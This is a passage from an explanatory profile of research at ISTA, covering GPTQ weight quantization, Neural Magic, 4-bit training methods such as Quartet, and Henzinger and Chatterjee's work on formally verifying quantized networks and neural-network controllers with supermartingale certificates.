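Here H = 2XXᵀ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the error, and (H⁻¹)_:,q is column q of its inverse. H depends on how the inputs vary together, so GPTQ can compensate for rounding one weight by adjusting others whose inputs behave similarly. Suppose two inputs are nearly always equal, both have a weight of 0.4, and the grid contains only whole numbers. Ordinary rounding turns both weights into 0, so the output is 0 when it should be 0.8 times the input. GPTQ rounds the first weight to 0 and raises the second to about 0.8, which then rounds to 1, reducing the error from 0.8 to 0.2 times the input.

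Alistarh's group had already used the formula earlier in 2022 in a method called Optimal Brain Quantization, which took about an hour for a network of 25 million weights. That method chose the best weight to round next separately for each row, so every row needed its own series of inverse matrices. Frantar and colleagues found that the rounding order makes little difference in large layers. GPTQ therefore goes through the columns in the same order for every row, and because H depends only on the inputs, all the rows can share one series of inverses. In a layer with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, this cuts the work by a factor of 10,000.

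Two further changes made the method usable on the largest models. The program works through the columns in blocks of 128, so the GPU spends less time fetching data. It also calculates in advance the parts of H⁻¹ it needs, using a numerically stable method called Cholesky decomposition. Without this, small numerical errors built up and ruined at least a few layers in almost any model with more than a few billion weights.

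Frantar and colleagues tested GPTQ on OPT, a family of openly available language models. They measured perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next tokens (words or parts of words).

| Weights in the model | 16 bits | 4 bits, nearest value | 4 bits, GPTQ | 3 bits, nearest value | 3 bits, GPTQ |
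|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 27.65 | 37.28 | 31.12 | 1,300 | 53.85 |
| 1.3 billion | 14.63 | 48.17 | 15.47 | 13,000 | 20.97 |
| 13 billion | 10.13 | 11.32 | 10.31 | 3,400 | 11.61 |
| 66 billion | 9.34 | 110 | 9.55 | 6,100 | 14.16 |
| 175 billion | 8.34 | 10.54 | 8.37 | 7,300 | 8.68 |

With its weights stored at 4 bits each, the largest model lost almost no accuracy. Small models lost more, and so did the model with 66 billion weights at 3 bits, possibly because many units in its early layers were inactive. At 3 bits, the largest model fitted on a single A100 GPU and produced text 3.25 times as fast as the original did on five. The speedup came from reading fewer bytes from memory. GPTQ did not reduce the arithmetic, because the GPU still had to convert the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying.

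The models in these tests are long out of date, but GPTQ is still in use. Alistarh once counted 55 million downloads of GPTQ-compressed models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Researchers still compare new methods with GPTQ, as in *G²PTQ* (September 2026).

### Neural Magic

Alistarh moved from compressing gradients to compressing weights through Neural Magic, a company that Shavit and Alex Matveev, a research scientist at MIT, founded in 2018. Neural Magic's *Deep Learning on CPUs* (2020) describes the company's first product, software for running neural networks fast on ordinary Intel processors. One of the founders' ideas was to use sparse models, in which many weights are zero and the processor can skip them. When the founders asked Alistarh to join, he found that some of his work on gradients could be extended to weights.

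He became a founding employee and led the company's machine learning research alongside his post in Austria. According to ISTA (2025), the collaboration between the company and the institute produced both GPTQ and SparseGPT, which sets some of a language model's weights to zero without retraining it. The ERC's ScaleML grant also helped fund Frantar and Alistarh's work on GPTQ, although the grant was for distributed training.

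Neural Magic kept some of its software closed but released the compression methods as open source, which Alistarh thought was the easiest way to work with universities. It later also sold software for running language models on GPUs, and became a leading contributor to vLLM, an open-source program from Berkeley that serves models to many users at once. Red Hat, an American open-source software company, completed its purchase of Neural Magic on 13 January 2025, as AIwire reported in *Red Hat Completes Acquisition of Neural Magic* (2025). Red Hat planned to build vLLM and Neural Magic's compression tools into its AI products. This sale was the first major one of a start-up that had collaborated with ISTA. Alistarh now works for both Red Hat and ISTA, and Frantar went to OpenAI after finishing his doctorate in 2024.

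### Training in four bits

GPTQ compresses a model only after it has been trained, so it doesn't reduce the cost of training. In 2025 the group published a method for training in 4 bits from the start. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips can multiply 4-bit numbers directly, at about twice the speed of 8-bit ones. The 4-bit format has one bit for the sign, two for the exponent and one for the fraction, and its largest value is 6. To cover a wider range, blocks of numbers share a scale factor. In the MXFP4 format, each block of 32 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, which brings the average to 4.25 bits per number.

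Each training step has a forward pass, which calculates the network's output, and a backward pass, which calculates the gradients. Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, found that the two need different kinds of rounding. The forward pass works best when the rounding error is smallest, so Quartet rounds to the nearest value. In the backward pass it rounds at random, as QSGD does. Rounding gradients to the nearest value gave better results in short runs, but random rounding did better once training used more than about 400 tokens per weight. Before rounding, Quartet also applies a Hadamard transform, a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions, to each block of 32 numbers, which spreads any extreme value across the whole block.

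To compare methods, Castro and colleagues extended a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss (its average prediction error) from the number of weights N and the number of training tokens D:

L = (A/(N·e_N)^α + B/(D·e_D)^β)^γ + E

They fitted the constants A, B, E, α, β and γ to training runs at 8 bits. The factors e_N and e_D measure the damage done by low precision, and both equal 1 if there is none. Quartet scored 0.64 for e_N and 0.94 for e_D, so its models did about as well as 8-bit models with 64 per cent of the weights and 94 per cent of the data. The strongest earlier 4-bit method scored 0.50 and 0.15.

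Training with Quartet was up to about 1.8 times as fast as training with 8 bits and 2.6 times as fast as with 16, measured on the layers of a network running on one type of consumer GPU. This speed is the basis for the word "optimal" in the paper's full title. A 4-bit model is worse than an 8-bit model of the same size trained on the same data, but with the same amount of computation a developer can train a larger model or use more data, which more than makes up for the loss at some combinations of model size and data. Most of the tests used models with 30 to 200 million weights, and one used a model with 7 billion to check that training remained stable.

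A few months earlier, another team had reported 4-bit training in *Optimizing Large Language Model Training Using FP4 Quantization* (2025). Its models, with up to 13 billion weights, performed about as well as 16-bit ones after training on 100 billion tokens. Castro and colleagues classify that approach as quantizing only the forward pass, which accounts for about a third of training computation.

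*Quartet II* (Panferov, Schultheis and colleagues, 2026), the group's next version, reduced the noise from random rounding. It uses NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, in which 16 numbers share a scale factor. On normally distributed test data, random rounding had a mean squared error of 0.0235, against 0.0090 for rounding to the nearest value. The paper's method, MS-EDEN, is right on average, like random rounding, but has an error of only 0.0094. It randomly rotates a block of 128 numbers, treated as a vector, and rounds them to the nearest value. After the rotation, this rounding gets the vector's direction right on average and only its length slightly wrong, which a correction factor between about 0.94 and 1.06 can fix. The 8-bit scale factors are too coarse to store such small corrections exactly, so MS-EDEN rounds the corrected scale factors at random. This adds much less noise than randomly rounding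 the 4-bit numbers, because 8-bit numbers lie closer together.

In training runs with up to 1.9 billion weights and 38 billion tokens, Quartet II reduced the gap in loss between NVFP4 and 16-bit training by 15 to 25 per cent compared with earlier NVFP4 methods. The trained models showed no significant difference between the 4-bit methods on standard tasks. On a consumer GPU, the main layers ran more than four times as fast as at 16 bits, but on NVIDIA's B200 data-centre chip there was no speedup below about 3 billion weights and a 2.5-fold speedup at 22 billion.

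### What compression costs

Much of the evidence that compression harms accuracy comes from the group's own papers. Panferov and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that even the best 4-bit training methods lost significant accuracy compared with 8 and 16 bits. Red Hat's *Dan Alistarh* includes a summary of an article he co-wrote, which describes compressed versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 as having "near-perfect accuracy". Both can be true because compressing a finished model is easier than doing every multiplication of its training in 4 bits. How much accuracy a compressed model keeps also depends on the model and the number of bits. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, OPT with 175 billion weights scored slightly better after GPTQ had compressed it to 3 bits, while BLOOM, a model of similar size, fell from 67.4 to 65.1 per cent.

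The group usually responds to such losses by improving the format. In the GPTQ experiments, giving every 128 weights their own scale added about 0.15 bits per weight and brought BLOOM back to 67.9 per cent. Average scores can still hide harm to particular groups of people. Frantar and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that they had measured only standard accuracy, and called for a thorough study of the effects on bias. In 2023 Alistarh and two of his doctoral students published such a study, but it covered image recognition networks with some of their weights removed, so it did not settle the question for quantized language models. Average scores also do not guarantee how a network will behave on any single input, which is why Henzinger's group worked on verifying quantized networks.

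## Henzinger and Chatterjee: proving that neural networks behave

Around 2020, part of Henzinger's research group turned to proving how neural networks behave. He did much of this work with Krishnendu Chatterjee, who leads a separate group at ISTA. Chatterjee earned his doctorate under Henzinger at Berkeley in 2007 with a thesis on games that involve chance. He became an assistant professor at ISTA in June 2009, according to IST Austria, three months before Henzinger became president. The two taught a course on formal methods together from 2011 to 2013.

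Two of those students connected the groups. Henzinger supervised Mathias Lechner, who arrived in September 2018 and wrote *Learning Verifiable Representations* (Lechner, 2022). Chatterjee supervised Đorđe Žikelić, who first came to ISTA as an intern in 2016 and wrote *Automated verification and control of infinite state stochastic systems* (Žikelić, 2023). From 2021 to 2023 the two professors published eight papers together on neural networks, and both students co-authored all eight.

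### Two routes to neural networks

Chatterjee came to the problem through probabilistic programs, which make some of their choices at random. A basic question about such a program is whether it will ever stop. In 2013 Aleksandar Chakarov and Sriram Sankaranarayanan, working elsewhere, introduced a way to prove that it will. They attach a number to every state of the program and show that the number falls on average at each step. If the number can't go below zero, the program stops with probability 1. During his internship, Žikelić worked with Chatterjee on related questions. A machine that a neural network steers through random disturbances poses much the same problem, so the method could be applied there too. In a research statement, Žikelić (2026) says the method is attractive because it gives formal guarantees, works for systems with infinitely many states, and runs automatically.

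Henzinger came to this work through Lechner, who had studied at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university. Lechner's supervisor there, Radu Grosu, introduced him to Henzinger, and in 2019 the three published a paper with others on small, worm-inspired networks for controlling robots. Lechner then moved on to verifying networks, starting with quantized ones.

### Why rounding makes proofs harder

To verify a network, a program has to show that every input meeting one condition leads to an output meeting another. For an image classifier, the claim might be that changing each pixel by up to ε never alters the answer. There are far too many possible changes to test one at a time.

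Most verification methods treat the network's numbers as exact. A typical unit adds up its inputs and replaces a negative result with 0, so the graph of its output is two straight lines, which standard optimisation methods handle well. A quantized unit also rounds the result and caps it at a maximum. At 8 bits, the two lines become a staircase with up to 256 levels, and each further bit doubles that number.

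A proof about the exact network may not hold for the rounded one. In 2020 Henzinger, Lechner and Mirco Giacobbe built a network that met or broke its specification depending on the number of bits, and they found the same discrepancy in practical networks. Adding bits can even make a network less robust.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that rounding also makes the problem harder in theory. With exact numbers, searching for an input that breaks the property is NP-complete, so such an input may take very long to find but is quick to check. With quantized numbers, the problem is PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as hard as deciding whether statements such as "for every x there is a y such that, for every z, …" are true. Computer scientists believe that deciding such statements is harder than solving any NP-complete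 problem.

The proof encodes truth tables in the bits of single numbers, so it needs numbers with exponentially many bits. It therefore doesn't show that 4-bit or 8-bit networks are harder to verify in this sense. At a fixed bit width, an input that breaks the property is again short and quick to check.

The practical half of the paper is about speed. The program first calculates the range of values each unit can take. If a unit's total can never be negative, for example, the solver can skip the negative case. Henzinger and colleagues tested this on a 6-bit network with 52,650 weights that recognises handwritten digits. When each pixel's value could change by up to 2, their method settled 95 per cent of the cases, compared with 20 per cent for the best earlier set-up. When it could change by up to 4, the figures were 56 and 1 per cent.

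They reported a speed-up of three orders of magnitude, but some of that came from a better solver. With the same solver, the median time fell by a factor of about 560. Huang, Wu and colleagues later reported better scaling with integer programming, in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2023).

### Controllers with random weights

When a neural network controls a machine, each action affects the next input, so a safety proof has to cover the whole sequence. In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) studied a difficult case, the Bayesian neural network, which draws each weight from a probability distribution instead of giving it a fixed value. Since the usual bell curve allows any value, there is always some chance of drawing weights that produce a dangerous action.

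To solve this, they reject any draw in which a weight lies further than ε from its average. They then look for a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe one, and that the system cannot leave in a single step with any permitted weights. If such a set exists, the system always stays inside it and so never reaches an unsafe state.

A second, ordinary neural network learns the boundary of this set. A solver then searches for a state inside the set from which some permitted weights would take the system outside it. If the solver finds one, the program adds it to the training data and retrains the second network. Once a proof succeeds, the program raises ε and tries to prove safety for a wider range of weights.

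The tests covered an unstable linear system and a pendulum that has to stay upright, each with two state variables, and an agent avoiding an intruder, with three. When every layer except the first had random weights, Lechner and colleagues proved all three controllers safe for weights within two standard deviations of their averages. Without retraining on the solver's findings, they could not verify five of the six controllers they tried at all. The method assumes that the machine follows its equations exactly, with no random disturbances.

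### A bound on the chance of failure

In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) added random disturbances. At each step, the next state is f(x, u, ω), where x is the current state, u is the controller's action and ω is random noise with a known distribution. The aim is to prove that, with probability at least p, the controller reaches a target region without first entering an unsafe one, with no limit on the number of steps.

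The proof relies on a function V that assigns a number to every state. The paper calls V a reach-avoid supermartingale, and it has to meet four conditions:

1. V is never negative.
2. V is at most 1 in every starting state.
3. V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
4. In every state outside the target where V is at most 1/(1 − p), the expected value of V after the next step is lower than its current value by at least some fixed ε > 0.

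If p = 0.95, then 1/(1 − p) = 20. V starts at 1 or less and has to rise to at least 20 before the system can enter an unsafe state, but V tends to fall. Similarly, a gambler who starts with €1, can't borrow, and plays a game that never favours the player has at most a one in 20 chance of ever holding €20.

This follows from the average value of V at the moment the system either reaches the target or enters a state where V is 20 or more. If q is the probability that V gets to 20 first, that average is at least 20q, because V never goes below zero. V falls on average at every step, so the average can't exceed the starting value, which is at most 1. That gives 20q ≤ 1, so q is at most 5 per cent. For any other p, the same argument gives q ≤ 1 − p.

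This shows that the system probably avoids danger, but it could still run for ever without reaching the target. Condition 4 rules this out. V starts at 1 or less, decreases by at least ε per step on average and can't become negative, so the expected number of steps before the system stops is at most 1/ε. The system therefore stops with probability 1, and it stops in the target with probability at least 95 per cent.

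### Finding V and checking it

Both V and the controller are neural networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 units. The program first trains the controller by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the target and a penalty for entering the unsafe region. It then trains V to meet the conditions at a sample of states. Meeting them at those states doesn't prove that V meets them at the states in between, so a separate program, the verifier, has to cover all of them.

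Condition 1 holds automatically, because the last layer of V can only output positive numbers. For conditions 2 and 3, the verifier divides the state space into small cells and calculates bounds on V that hold throughout each cell. Condition 4 is harder because it involves an average over the noise. The verifier checks it only at the points of a grid, but tests for a larger fall there than the condition requires.

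The extra margin depends on Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If V has the constant L_V, moving a distance d changes V by at most L_V × d. Let L_f and L_π be the constants of the equations and the controller, and suppose that every state lies within a distance τ of a grid point. Between a grid point and a nearby state:

- the current value of V can be lower by up to τL_V;
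- the controller's action can differ by up to τL_π, so the next state can differ by up to τL_f(1 + L_π), and the expected value of V there can be higher by up to τL_V·L_f(1 + L_π).

Together these make τK, where K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1). If V falls on average by more than τK at a grid point, it must also fall on average at every nearby state. For example, if L_V = 5, L_f = L_π = 1 and τ = 0.01, then K is 15 and V must fall on average by more than 0.15 at each grid point.

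If a check fails, the program adds the offending states to the training data, retrains both networks and tries again with a finer grid. It also penalises large Lipschitz constants during training, so a coarser grid is enough. After three hours it stops and returns "unknown", which doesn't mean the controller is unsafe. Mistakes in training can't produce a false proof, because the guarantee depends only on the verifier.

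Žikelić and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, each with two state variables. The table gives the highest probability of success they could prove. For comparison, they adapted their own earlier certificate, which shows only that a system will eventually reach its target. The last column gives results when the method starts from a controller trained with 20 rounds of reinforcement learning instead of 100.

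| Task | Earlier certificate | New certificate | New certificate, weaker starting controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% | 96.7% |
| Inverted pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% | Failed |
| Collision avoidance | Failed | 90.4% | 80.9% |

When they kept the weaker controllers fixed and trained only V, they could not prove a guarantee for any of the three. When they retrained the controller along with V, they could prove one for two of them. On the linear system, starting from the weaker controller led to the better guarantee, so the percentages depend partly on how well the search went.

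These are lower bounds, so the controllers may do better in practice, but the bounds are still far below what a dangerous machine would need. Lechner and colleagues had written a year earlier that even 99.9 per cent would not be enough for self-driving cars if millions of them were on the road.

### Models and size

The main objection to this work is that it needs a mathematical model of the environment. If the real pendulum has more friction than the equations allow, the guarantee does not apply to it. Someone also has to supply the noise distribution and define the unsafe states. For a language model, nobody can write down equations for the people who use it, or mark out harmful answers as a region of space.

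Size is the other difficulty. The network for V has about 17,000 weights, roughly a ten-millionth as many as the largest model that Alistarh's group compressed with GPTQ. The grid limits the method even more. With 1,000 points along each axis, it has a million points for two state variables and a trillion for four. Lechner and colleagues acknowledged that all methods of verifying neural networks are hard to scale because of the problem's underlying complexity.

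Later work eases some of these limits. In *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (2023), Žikelić, Lechner, Abhinav Verma, Chatterjee and Henzinger divided a task into smaller ones, each with its own controller and certificate. If each of three consecutive stages succeeds with probability at least 95 per cent, the whole task succeeds with probability at least 0.95³, or about 86 per cent. This helps with long tasks, but each stage still needs a model.

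Runtime monitoring checks a system while it operates, without requiring a proof in advance. Henzinger began working on monitors for neural networks with Anna Lukina and Christian Schilling in about 2019, and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) cites two of their papers. In 2025 he, Žikelić and three others published *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, which deals with systems whose equations are unknown. Such a monitor uses the states observed so far to predict whether the system is heading toward unsafe behavior. This answers the objection about models, but a warning can come too late, a weakness that a proof in advance doesn't have. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) combines monitoring with the kind of certificate described above.

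Another approach is to choose networks that are easier to verify. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025), whose first author is Fabian Kresse, uses networks built from logic gates such as AND and OR instead of weighted sums. The network is then a Boolean formula, and a standard solver can check a property for all inputs without first translating arithmetic into bits. In experiments, these networks could be verified efficiently for robustness and fairness while still predicting well. The networks tested were small, and the paper leaves complex image classification to future work.

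### Links with Lampert and Alistarh

Henzinger and Chatterjee worked far more with each other than with ISTA's machine learning groups. Chatterjee's publication list from 2016 to early 2024 includes one paper with Lampert and none with Alistarh. The paper with Lampert, from 2019, used decision trees, a simple kind of machine learning model, to represent strategies compactly. The logic gate paper may be joint work by Henzinger's and Lampert's groups, but ISTA's publication list names only Kresse.

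The links in teaching were closer. Lampert and Sepp Hochreiter from Linz sat on the committee for Lechner's thesis, in which Lechner thanked Lampert and Chatterjee as "immense sources of knowledge in machine learning and formal verification". Alistarh, Chatterjee and Vladimir Kolmogorov have taught ISTA's core computer science course together every spring since 2020, according to Chatterjee's homepage.

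Quantization was the most obvious subject for a joint project, since Alistarh's group was compressing networks while Henzinger's was verifying compressed ones. No joint paper by the two has turned up. The practical example in the 2020 paper on quantized networks came from industry, a Tesla chip designed to run 8-bit networks. Most of Lechner's machine learning collaborators were also outside ISTA, at TU Wien and MIT.
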